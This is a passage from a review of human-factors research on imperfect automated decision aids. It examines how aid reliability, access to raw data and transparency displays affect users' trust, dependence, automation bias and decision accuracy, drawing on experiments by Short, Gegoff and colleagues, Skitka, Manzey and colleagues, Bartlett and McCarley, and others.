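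A compelling cue can still be worth using. With cues wrong in 17% of trials, overall accuracy in the block search works out to about 76% with the arrow and 74% with the picture. The arrow also saved about 10 seconds compared with unaided search, while the picture made people slower. By the same calculation, the arrow gives higher accuracy than the picture if it is right more than about 77% of the time. This comparison assumes that all errors are equally serious, which would not be true for a soldier who might fire on the wrong vehicle.

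### Choosing a design

The right design depends mainly on how much time the user has and what a wrong action would do. The experiments support several choices, each under fairly narrow conditions:

| Design choice | Where the evidence comes from | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Organise information and leave the decision to the user | Rovira and colleagues: military simulation, aids 60% or 80% reliable | No clear protection at 60% |
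| Show the aircraft's condition instead of a command | Sarter and Schroeder: 27 pilots, aid 70% reliable | Wrong status information also did harm |
| Grade the alarms and let users check the data | Wiczorek and Manzey: laboratory simulation with a concurrent task | No advantage over binary alarms when checks cost more |
| Update the aid's confidence for each case | McGuirl and Sarter: 30 instructor pilots in an icing simulator | Cannot expose an aid that is confidently wrong |
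| Keep the evidence for a comparison in view | Warden and colleagues: students searching for lookalike objects | Slower than a cue that gives the location |

The block search also suggests combining the arrow with the picture of the target, which Warden and colleagues did not test. The arrow could lead the user to an object, and the picture could then appear beside it. That would keep most of the arrow's speed and make the comparison quick enough to do every time, though users who already trusted the arrow might still ignore the picture.

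## Experiments that vary reliability and data access together

The experiments so far mostly varied either how good an aid was or what its users could see. Testing whether raw data make up for an unreliable aid requires varying both. Suppose people decide correctly in 90% of cases with a good aid and 70% with a poor one. If raw data add 5 percentage points to each figure, they help, but people still do 20 points worse with the poor aid. Raw data make up for unreliability only if they help more when the aid is worse. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

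There is a simple reason to expect one. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting the aid's output corrects an error if the output was wrong and creates one if it was right. Let r be the aid's reliability, k the share of its wrong outputs that people reject because of the data, and j the share of its right outputs that they reject because of the data:

Change in accuracy = k × (1 − r) − j × r

If seeing the raw data lets people correct half of the aid's errors (k = 0.5) but also makes them reject 10% of its correct answers (j = 0.1), it raises accuracy by 8 percentage points with an aid that is 70% reliable (0.15 − 0.07) and lowers it by 4 points with one that is 90% reliable (0.05 − 0.09). The less reliable aid makes three times as many errors for people to catch and gives fewer correct answers for them to reject by mistake.

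Raw data can help people reject the aid more often when it is wrong (k) than when it is right (j) only if the data can contradict the aid. The on-screen map in Death Valley could not. If data that always agree with the aid still make people more sceptical, they reject its right and wrong answers equally often (k equals j), and their accuracy falls whenever the aid is right more than half the time.

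### Snowfall forecasts and school closures

Short (2026) varied both forecast reliability and access to raw data in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a master's thesis from Colorado State University. Students advised an imaginary school whether to close the next day, using the rule that it should close for 6 inches of snow or more. In each trial, they saw a forecast from a fictitious weather service, made their decision and then learned how much snow had fallen. Each student completed ten trials with a service that gave only a forecast and ten with a service that also gave raw data. For about half of the students, following the forecasts led to the right decision in 7 of 10 trials with each service, and for the rest in 9 of 10. Short did not tell the students these figures.

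The raw data were four cues. Three icons showed temperature, humidity and air pressure, each in red if it favoured heavy snow and in black if it did not. A map showed the school, the storm and the wind direction, so students could work out whether the storm would reach the school. One cue favouring heavy snow meant 2 to 4 inches, two meant 4 to 6, three meant 6 to 8 and four meant 8 to 10. Students had a key to the icons, but Short did not give them this scale.

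In the first experiment, with 202 people in the analysis, the cues always matched the forecast, as if the service had read the evidence correctly but the weather had turned out differently. In the second, with 161 people, the cues matched the snow that actually fell, as if the service had miscalculated, so a student who read the cues well could spot a wrong forecast in advance.

When the data merely agreed with the forecast, students trusted individual forecasts more, by about half a point on a six-point scale. Their trust in the service after the ten trials did not change, nor did their dependence on the 70% reliable service. Yet they made worse decisions. For the 70% service, the estimated effect corresponds to a fall in accuracy from 70% to about 62%.

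This fall is puzzling. If students followed the forecasts equally often with and without the data, their accuracy could only fall because they rejected different forecasts, more of which were right. The list of forecasts in the thesis suggests why this may have happened. Each service had its own fixed set of ten, so students did not judge the same forecasts with and without the data. They also followed forecasts less often the closer these came to 6 inches, the border between closing and staying open. Consider a student who ignored the cues altogether, kept the school open whenever the forecast was exactly 6 inches, and followed every other forecast. The scores would have been:

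| Reliability of the service | Forecast only | Forecast with raw data |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 90% | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The loss in accuracy may therefore come at least partly from the choice of forecasts rather than the data. The experiment is only weak evidence that redundant data do harm, but it provides no evidence that they help.

The second experiment used the same forecasts, but this time the data could contradict them. When students had the data, they now followed the 70% service about 8 percentage points less often, while their dependence on the 90% service hardly changed. Final trust rose by 0.45 points with the 70% service and by almost nothing with the 90% service. Reliability and data access therefore interacted in the expected direction, but only for trust. Accuracy did not improve significantly at either level of reliability.

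Students became more sceptical of the poorer service, but they were not good at picking out its wrong forecasts. The estimated gain in accuracy with the 70% service was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Accuracy would have risen by about 8 points if all the extra rejections had been of wrong forecasts, and by 30 if students had caught every error.

It is fairer to compare the two experiments on students' accuracy when they had the data, because the forecasts were identical. Students seemed to do better when the data made it possible to detect errors, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

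One likely reason for the small benefit is that the cues were hard to interpret. Several students told Short that the cues confused them. Even someone who knew the scale could not always have used it, because two cues in favour of heavy snow could mean either 4 or 6 inches. The same cues could therefore fit both a forecast of 4 inches and an actual fall of 6, a mismatch that was one of the errors students had to catch.

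The rise in trust is also hard to explain, since students depended less on the service they trusted more. Short suggests that they trusted the cues and not the forecast. But final trust differed between the two experiments mainly because students in one gave lower ratings to the service without data, which worked the same way in both. Perhaps a service that showed no evidence looked worse to students who could compare it with one that showed informative evidence.

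Students liked having the raw data whether or not it improved their decisions. In the first experiment, 78% preferred the service with data, as did 84% in the second. More than half in each experiment also thought that this service made more accurate forecasts, although the two services were equally reliable.

The experiment's design can't support Short's firm conclusion that a highly reliable aid does not need to show its data. With ten trials per service, the 90% group saw just one wrong forecast from each, so they had almost no chance to benefit from the data. Nothing was at stake for the students. The experiment also had no condition in which they judged the cues without a forecast, so it can't show whether they understood the cues well enough to check the forecasts.

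The thesis also treats dependence as excessive if people follow a 70% reliable service more than 70% of the time. But someone with no other information does best to follow every forecast, by the earlier arithmetic on probability matching. Dependence should fall towards 70% only if the user can tell which forecasts are wrong.

### An aid that shows its working

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that more information helps most with an unreliable aid. The experiment varied transparency, meaning information about what an aid is doing and why. This information can include raw data, the aid's reasoning or its confidence.

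The 193 participants, mostly students, chose between two crewless vehicles for each of 120 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and hazards along the route such as thunderstorms. An aid named one vehicle as its Plan A and the other as Plan B. It sometimes erred by missing a hazard or miscalculating its effect. The aid was 65% reliable for one group and 90% reliable for the other. The instructions described its approximate reliability without giving the percentage.

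All participants could see the hazards and their effects on a map, so everyone had the raw data. The simpler display showed the aid's final score for each vehicle. The fuller display also had a chart showing which hazards the aid had counted and how much it had added to or subtracted from the score for each. If the aid had overlooked a thunderstorm, the chart had no symbol for it, so a participant could find the error by comparing the chart with the map instead of recalculating the whole score.

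Participants chose a plan and reported whether the aid's information was accurate. When Plan A was right, those with the fuller display got both answers right in 94% of cases on average, compared with 88% for those with the simpler one. With the simpler display, this rate was clearly lower for the 65% aid than for the 90% aid, but with the fuller display it did not differ significantly between the two. Participants with the fuller display also took less time to reach a correct decision, 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18, and reported a lower workload.

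The fuller display was much less useful when Plan A was wrong. Participants with the 90% aid rejected 65% of its wrong plans with the fuller display and 67% with the simpler one. Participants with the 65% aid rejected more of its wrong plans (76% with the fuller display), which suggests that those with the better aid checked it less carefully. But Gegoff and colleagues did not record eye movements, so they could not rule out that participants looked at the evidence and misunderstood it.

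These figures allow a rough estimate of how much unreliability the fuller display made tolerable. Suppose that every error in the aid's information led to a wrong plan, and use the average hit rate of 94% for both aids:

- 65% aid: 0.65 × 0.94 + 0.35 × 0.76 = 0.88
- 90% aid: 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.65 = 0.91

The aids differed by 25 points, but the decisions differed by only about 3. Some of the errors were harmless because Plan A was still the better choice, so both results would be somewhat higher. People can evidently do well with a poor aid if they can see its errors, have exact data and have up to a minute for each decision with nothing else to do.

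Gegoff and colleagues describe the result as less disuse of good advice, but participants who accepted a correct Plan A did not score a hit if they wrongly called its information inaccurate. Some of the improvement may therefore come from people judging the information better rather than accepting good advice more often.

Trust was higher with the 90% aid, but the display did not affect it at either level of reliability. Short cites this experiment as the reason for expecting transparency to narrow the gap in trust, although the display's benefit was in performance. In Short's second experiment, transparency changed trust but did not clearly improve accuracy.

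### Earlier experiments point in several directions

Both Short and Gegoff et al. summarise a 2020 experiment by Hussein and colleagues in which 32 people worked with a simulated swarm of vehicles. The aid was 70% or 90% reliable, with or without transparency. Transparency improved trust and accuracy about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. Trust based on the aid's reliability was associated with rejecting fewer of its errors, and trust based on transparency with rejecting more. This is a good argument for making even a reliable aid transparent, though 32 people may be too few to reveal an interaction between transparency and reliability.

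Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, found no effect of transparency or reliability on performance. Participants watched a simulated squad of soldiers with a small robot and looked for targets in the surroundings. The robot was right either always or about two-thirds of the time. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), the robot always explained its actions, its reasons and the expected outcome, and in some trials also showed the logic behind its decisions. Participants therefore had a good deal of information about the robot in every trial. They also did not have to act on the robot's output to find targets, so understanding the robot better could hardly have improved their scores.

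People who had seen the robot make an error trusted it less. They rated its reliability lower even when it made no more mistakes, and their ratings recovered slowly. The extra information raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

More information can also reduce trust in a poor aid. In *On the Dual Nature of Transparency and Reliability*, Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017) had people run a simulated coffee factory with an automated system. The system was 65% or 95% reliable and showed one or several lines about what it was doing. With several lines, people trusted the 65% system less, at least on the positively worded items of one questionnaire. With one line, low reliability did not reduce trust. Kaltenbach and Dolgov think these users had little sense of the system's history and that its errors were easy to correct.

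This is the opposite of the result in Short's second experiment, where data raised trust in the poorer service. Both results can make sense, because trust should fall if the display mainly makes errors more noticeable, but trust in the whole arrangement may rise if the display lets people catch errors before they act.

People may also lack the time to use the information. In *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, Lehman (2019) varied the reliability of an automated aid and compared three levels of transparency in a simulated military intelligence task. Participants trusted the more reliable aid more, but transparency affected neither their trust nor how often they handed the task over to the aid. Lehman thinks the main task may have kept them too busy to read more than the recommendation. They were also reluctant to give up control, even when they ran out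 of time as a result.

The table shows what more information did in each experiment:

| Study | Task | Reliability | What was shown | Trust | Dependence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, experiment 1 | Closing a school for snow | 70%, 90% | Raw data that agreed with the forecast | Higher per trial, no change at the end | No clear change | Lower |
| Short, experiment 2 | Closing a school for snow | 70%, 90% | Raw data that could expose errors | Higher; at the end, only with the 70% service | Lower, mainly with the 70% service | No clear change |
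| Gegoff and colleagues | Choosing a vehicle | 65%, 90% | How the aid had used the raw data | No change | Not measured separately | More hits, mainly with the 65% aid; no clear change for wrong plans |
| Hussein and colleagues | Managing a swarm | 70%, 90% | Transparency, present or absent | Higher | No effect reported | Higher at both levels |
| Wright and colleagues | Watching a squad and finding targets | 67%, 100% | The robot's underlying logic | Higher only for some functions | – | No change |
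| Kaltenbach and Dolgov | Making coffee | 65%, 95% | Several lines of system information instead of one | Lower with the 65% system | – | – |
| Lehman | Military intelligence | Low, high | Three levels of explanation | No change | No change | – |

Only Gegoff and colleagues found that information improved decisions more with a poor aid than with a good one. Their task was also the one where comparing the display with the raw data could reveal each error exactly. Short's second experiment comes closest to directly testing access to raw data, but the evidence participants had was too vague to reveal errors exactly.

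### What the averages hide

Reviews of transparency give a more favourable picture. The largest set of pooled results comes from Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. Short lists their average effects of introducing or increasing transparency, in routine work and when the aid failed:

| Measure | Overall | Routine work | Aid failure |
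|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

The overall effects on trust and errors are large. Transparency reduced errors in both situations, but by less than half as much when the aid failed, which is when users most need to notice a problem. The large rise in dependence after failures is good if people return to an aid that is working again, but harmful if they follow it while it is still wrong.

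Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, reports that transparency reduced the harm from an aid's failures in 12 of 15 studies, sometimes eliminating it, and never increased it. This count is encouraging, but it doesn't show how large the benefits were. Both the count and the pooled effects cover transparency in general, which for Wickens includes explanations, intuitive displays, statements of confidence and advance training as well as raw data, so neither result isolates the effect of giving people the data.

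Rajabiyazdi reached a much less favourable conclusion about transparency than Sargent and colleagues. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, objects that they did not say on what basis they compared their 81 studies. Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, and grouped them by how many types of information they added. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports that one set of ten comparable studies gave no basis for concluding that transparency improves performance on average. Ten studies leave too much uncertainty to prove that it has no effect, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias or study quality.

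In an experiment by Rajabiyazdi, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with a machine-learning aid. The aid explained its conclusions with a graph of the features that had influenced them, a set of decision rules, or both. There was no evidence that any of these explanations improved trust, dependence, performance or workload.

A positive average is compatible with results like these because the true effect varies between settings. In an invented example, transparency improves performance by 0.45 standard deviations on average, and the true effects are normally distributed around this average with a standard deviation of 0.45. Then 95% of them lie between about −0.43 and 1.33, and transparency does harm in about 16% of settings. More studies would estimate the average more precisely but would not narrow this range. Someone installing a new aid needs to know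 the range, which statisticians call a prediction interval, and what distinguishes the settings where transparency helps from those where it does harm.

Newer experiments suggest that the benefit depends partly on what kind of information people get. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions at sea. Telling people in advance which features of the situation the aid used made them follow its advice more and perform better. Showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation didn't help, although it had helped in McGuirl and Sarter's icing simulator.

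Results can differ even on similar tasks. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a 2025 paper that again used missions with crewless vehicles, found that fuller information made decisions faster but not more accurate. When the researchers combined this result with their earlier experiments on the same kind of task, fuller information did improve accuracy. When participants could choose how much information to see, they chose the fuller display on only 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, and having the choice did not improve their decisions. An aid can also be wrong on missions that seem easy, where people were less likely to choose the fuller display that might have exposed the error.

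## Why people overlook errors that the data would reveal

People can't see an error if they never open the display that shows it, but many who do open the display still fail to correct the error in time. They may not notice that the data contradict the aid, may notice and follow the aid anyway, or may act too late. Easier access to the data does little for someone who has already looked, so the choice of remedy depends on whether the user looked.

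*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on complacency and automation bias, which others had mostly treated as separate problems. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the user's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias takes the form of omission errors, in which users fail to act because the automation did not prompt them, and commission errors, in which they follow its wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency and most automation bias to attention. If they are right, few people would follow wrong advice after noticing evidence against it.

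### Instruments that nobody consults

In the NASA report *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

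Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they underestimated its accuracy, estimating on average that 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (r = 0.66). However, they gave these ratings afterwards, so they may have been describing what they had just done.

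The aid still raised the total score, from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100. The gain came from the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, where students with it got 83.0 right and those without it got 71.9. On the other 12, the totals imply that students with the aid got about 5.6 right and those without it about 11.8. An aid with these effects would have to be right in roughly 80% of events to avoid lowering the total score, by the break-even formula used earlier.

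In another experiment by Skitka, having a partner did not significantly change the number of errors of either kind. The experiment compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring the instruments. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no significant difference either. The co-pilots also had a competing task of their own, solving multiplication problems.

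To test whether people simply trust computers more than gauges, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions, which varied the stated reliability of the two sources. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students generally followed the more reliable source, and a similar scenario about a car gave almost the same average.

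Skitka concludes that people follow wrong instructions because they don't check, not because they discount what they find. The scenarios support this only indirectly, because the students saw both readings, knew how reliable each source was, and had nothing else to do. The simulated flights showed what students did but not where they looked, so some may have glanced at a gauge and still missed the conflict.

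### Looking without seeing

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tracked which raw data people checked, using a simulation that hid each reading until they clicked on it. In the first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a space capsule's life-support system and had to diagnose faults in its oxygen and nitrogen supply. Each click showed a reading for ten seconds, and the computer recorded it. One group of 14 had no aid. The other three groups had aids that diagnosed the fault, and two of these also recommended repairs or carried them out. The researchers had warned participants to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair.

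After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed it. Of those 18 people, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. The readings were good enough to identify the fault, since 13 of 14 people without an aid diagnosed it correctly.

People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. This suggests that the second group checked the readings only superficially. But noticing the conflict could also have caused the extra time, so the difference in pace doesn't explain why only some people noticed it.

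A second experiment, with 88 students, tested this more directly. As soon as participants had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what they had checked and seen. Eleven people had accepted it:

| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
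| Opened them all, knew that they contradicted the aid and followed it anyway | 1 |

Three of the four people in the middle row said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right. It was much lower. They may have misread it because they expected a normal value, or worked out afterwards what it must have been. In contrast, only 4 of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked. The numbers are small, but Manzey and colleagues also cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at their autopilot's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong.

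Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary data. A record that someone opened the data is therefore weak evidence that they checked the aid's diagnosis against it.

Manzey and colleagues expected complacency to reinforce itself. People would come to trust an aid that kept being right and check it less, and when nothing went wrong, they would check even less. The evidence was mixed. In the first experiment, participants gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened over 90% of the essential ones. In the second, 6 of 44 people followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones in a row, and 5 of 44 did so after 20. Trust rose as the aid kept being right, but people did not check the essential readings significantly less. However, the longest session lasted about two hours, and such habits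 may take months to form at work.

### Following the aid despite the evidence

Only one person in the second experiment knowingly followed the aid when the data contradicted it, and that person could not clearly explain why. This result and Skitka's scenarios suggest that people rarely defer to an aid deliberately, at least when the data are unambiguous. The pilots in the icing simulator also followed wrong advice, but they may have misread the shaking that contradicted it.

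People may follow an aid without weighing its advice at all. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used a computational model to examine how far people treat an aid as an advisor and how far its output triggers their response more directly. In an aircraft conflict detection task, people with the aid were more accurate than those working manually when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. Either process could produce this pattern, so accuracy alone can't show whether someone considered the evidence and overruled it.

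### Wrong advice, missing advice and late correction

An aid can fail by giving a wrong answer or by giving none. Earlier comparisons of the two were flawed because participants had different reasons to expect each kind of failure. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, avoided this problem by testing the aid's first failure. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, then, without warning, gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. A control group never had an aid.

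Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People whose aid gave no diagnosis were slower and somewhat less accurate, but many could evidently still work out the fault. Their errors came partly from being out of practice at watching the system. People given a wrong diagnosis also had a plausible answer to accept.

Missing prompts did a good deal of harm in Skitka's flights, probably because a monitoring aid that misses a fault gives the same output as it does when all is well. A missing diagnosis, by contrast, leaves an obvious gap when the user already knows there is a fault. The gauges in Skitka's flights returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked later could no longer see the event.

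Someone who discovers an error may already have lost time. In the life-support simulation, a repair took 60 seconds, and anyone who had ordered the wrong one had to keep the system stable by hand until a correct repair was complete. Having an aid may also have left some people less able to do this. In the first experiment, all groups worked without an aid in the first and last blocks. By the last block, people who had been carrying out repairs themselves had become better at keeping oxygen within its limits, but those whose aid had made the repairs had become slightly worse. The effect was weak and did not extend to diagnosing faults.

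*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is, because failures do more harm when more of the task is automated. The loss of manual control fits this pattern, but the acceptance of wrong diagnoses does not. The aid that only diagnosed misled 6 of 14 people, the one that also recommended actions misled 7, and the one that carried them out misled 5. With groups this small, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

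### Overriding an aid that is usually right

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In three experiments, Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people to judge whether a speckled image contained more orange or more blue, when 52% of the dots were one colour and 48% were the other. The experiments had 40, 37 and 36 participants, who judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid. They knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their own answer was correct.

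The aid improved people's accuracy from about 84% to 90%, but following it every time would have given 93%. If people corrected half of the aid's 7 errors per 100 images, they must also have rejected six or seven of its correct answers to end up with 10 errors.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven ways of combining a person's judgement with an aid's. The best is to weight each source of evidence by its quality, which gives:

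Combined d′ = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²)

Participants alone had a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.2, and the aid's was 3, so the best possible result was about 3.7. With the aid, they reached about 2.7. The table shows how far their d′ fell short of each strategy's. A negative number means they did better than the strategy.

| Strategy | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
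| Weight both sources by quality | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Weight both sources equally | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Adjust one's threshold ideally to the aid's verdict | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Answer "orange" if either says so | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Follow whichever is better alone | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Follow the aid in a random 93% of cases | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 |

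The first two strategies require an aid that reports the strength of its evidence, which it did in experiments 1 and 3. In experiment 2 the aid gave only a colour, and people benefited from it just as much. People in experiments 1 and 3 therefore seem to have made little use of the reported strength, perhaps because they were told only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be correct. Awarding points for right answers in experiment 3 did not solve the problem. People did worse than they would have by following the better judge, a difference that was statistically clear in the first two experiments and just missed the researchers' criterion in the third.

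People's overall sensitivity was closest to what following the aid in a random 93% of cases would produce, but they were probably not doing that. If they had been, the aid's verdict would have shifted their answers much more than it did. The match may be a coincidence, and none of the strategies fully explains how people used the aid.

People waste more of an aid's potential benefit when the aid is more valuable. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, gave 127 people a similar task and varied its difficulty and the aid's reliability. People fell furthest below the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. In both cases they had more reason to depend on the aid, but they did not increase their dependence enough.

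Differences in the raw data may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the evidence that people accept wrong advice too readily. The speckled images gave people their own impression on every trial before they had to answer, and that impression was often wrong. In the life-support simulation, people had to collect and compare readings before they had any view to compare with the aid's. People may therefore be encouraged to override an aid when ambiguous data are always in sight, but leave its errors uncorrected when the data are clear but take effort to read. This is only a likely explanation, because no experiment here varied both the clarity of the data and the effort needed to read them in the same task.

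### Noticing that an aid has become worse

Users who have learned how far to depend on an aid can still make mistakes if its reliability later falls without warning. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment on how large a drop must be before people notice it. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially right in 75% or 90% of cases. After a training phase, usually of 60 trials, its reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked its individual verdicts and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable.

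Tan and colleagues calculated how far the aid's reliability had to drop for half of the participants to report a decline. Within 40 trials, the drop was about 10 points whether the aid started at 90% or 75%. Within 100 trials, it was 4.6 points for the 90% aid and 2.5 for the 75% aid. Their estimates for the first 20 trials exceed 15 points, but these are extrapolated, since no drop in the experiment was larger than 10.

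The lower figure for the 75% aid does not mean that people monitored it better. The fitted model also gives the chance that a typical participant would report a decline within 100 trials, including when there was none:

| Actual drop | Aid starting at 75% | Aid starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

With the poorer aid, people were quick to report a decline whether or not one had happened. A real 5-point drop in reliability raised their rate of reporting a decline by 37 percentage points, compared with 46 for the better aid. This difference makes sense statistically, because an increase from 10 to 15 errors in 100 trials stands out more than an increase from 25 to 30. Tan and colleagues suggest that high initial reliability makes people more inclined to dismiss early errors as chance. That caution delays some true reports but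 prevents many false ones.

These participants knew a decline was possible and were asked to watch for it. Someone who uses an aid at work without expecting a change would probably need a larger drop or more time to notice one.

### Which of these faults access to data can correct

Access to raw data helps most when people skip checks because checking is laborious. In the life-support simulation, participants completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to rule out an alternative. Shortening the check should therefore help people catch some of the errors they miss. But the gauges in Skitka's study were on the screen throughout, and people still missed events on them, so displaying the data is not enough to make people attend to it. Other work can also keep people from checking, as it did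 in the chemical-plant experiments.

More data would not help people who look without registering what they see. A display that does the comparison for them is more likely to help, such as the chart in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues that showed which hazards the aid had counted. People without an aid almost always diagnosed the fault correctly, which is a reason to show the data before the aid's answer, but Bartlett and McCarley cite an earlier experiment in which people depended on an aid about equally whether its verdict came before or after the evidence. Asking users to commit to their own answer first would be a stronger measure, though it would lose much of the time that the aid saves.

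Raw data can keep users from knowingly following the automation over contrary evidence if they also know how far to trust each source, as participants did in Skitka's scenarios. Data can also help users respond sooner if the fault shows up while there is still time to act, but they can't restore a skill that the user has lost.

Access to the raw data does little to stop people from overriding an aid that is more accurate than they are, because they override it when they read the data differently. In the orange-and-blue task, people would have done better to ignore the image and accept all of the aid's verdicts. To realize this, they would have needed to know both their own accuracy and the aid's, which they couldn't learn from the image.

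A gradual decline in an aid's accuracy is hard to see in the data for any single case, because an aid that has dropped from 90% to 85% is still right most of the time. Users can detect the decline only by comparing the aid's errors over many cases, which few people can do from memory while working. Tan and colleagues recommend that interfaces summarise the aid's past performance. To produce that summary, someone must establish the correct answer in at least a sample of cases, including some where the user accepted the aid's output without checking.

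## Training in a system's limits: being told, and seeing it fail

Users can learn an aid's limits from a display that summarises its past errors, from working with the aid, or from practising with failures that a trainer has staged. In experiments, seeing an aid fail changed people's behaviour more than being warned that it might, but mainly for the kind of failure they had seen.

### Learning from use alone

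In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) studied how well people judge an aid's reliability from using it. Participants sorted ships into six classes. They gave their own answer, saw the aid's answer, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the correct class. They also estimated how likely the aid was to be right about the next ship. For some participants in one experiment, the aid's reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. In another experiment, it started at 90%, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships, and then returned to 90%.

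Participants' estimates of the aid's reliability were inaccurate at first, and after a period of poor performance they stayed low even when the aid had become reliable again. Participants accepted its advice more often when they thought it was more reliable than their own judgement, which is sensible given the earlier arithmetic on following an aid. But after a bad period, how often they accepted its advice matched their estimates of its reliability less closely.

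In a 2023 follow-up that Schuler describes, the aid was 60% reliable for some participants and 90% for others. People used it too little at first and were slow to adjust.

Some of this slowness is unavoidable, because people can't judge an aid's reliability well from a few cases. An aid that is 75% reliable will usually get between 11 and 18 of 20 answers right, so it could look anywhere from 55% to 90% reliable. After 100 answers, the usual range is still about 67% to 83%.

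People in the ship experiments also got the correct answer after every case, feedback that many users lack at work. If users check only the alarms and don't learn of the aid's misses in some other way, the aid will seem never to miss anything, and more experience will only strengthen this belief.

### Being told how often the aid is wrong

Telling users an aid's error rate could spare them this slow learning, but the figure has to be one they can use. Schuler reanalysed a drone experiment by Du and colleagues in which 60 students tracked a target while looking for threats in photographs. Each student completed 50 trials with a 74% reliable aid and 50 with a 90% reliable one. The researchers gave each student one of three descriptions of the aid's accuracy. For the 74% aid, these were:

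- Overall reliability: 74%
- Hit rate and correct-rejection rate: 87% and 69%
- PPV and NPV: 54% and 92%

All three describe the same 50 trials, but only the last directly shows how often an alarm or a silence is correct. To work this out from the hit and correct-rejection rates, students would also have had to estimate the share of trials with a threat.

The table shows what students did with the 74% aid in the second half of the trials:

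| What students knew | Alarms followed unchecked | Silences accepted unchecked | Points in 25 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 30% | 49% | 265 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 31% | 36% | 256 |
| PPV and NPV | 17% | 85% | 278 |

Students who knew the predictive values checked most alarms and usually accepted the aid's silence without checking, as expected from those values. They also scored highest with both aids. Most of their advantage came from the tracking task, because they spent less time checking photographs when the aid was silent. However, every group in this experiment received some information, so it can't show whether giving people information is better than giving them none.

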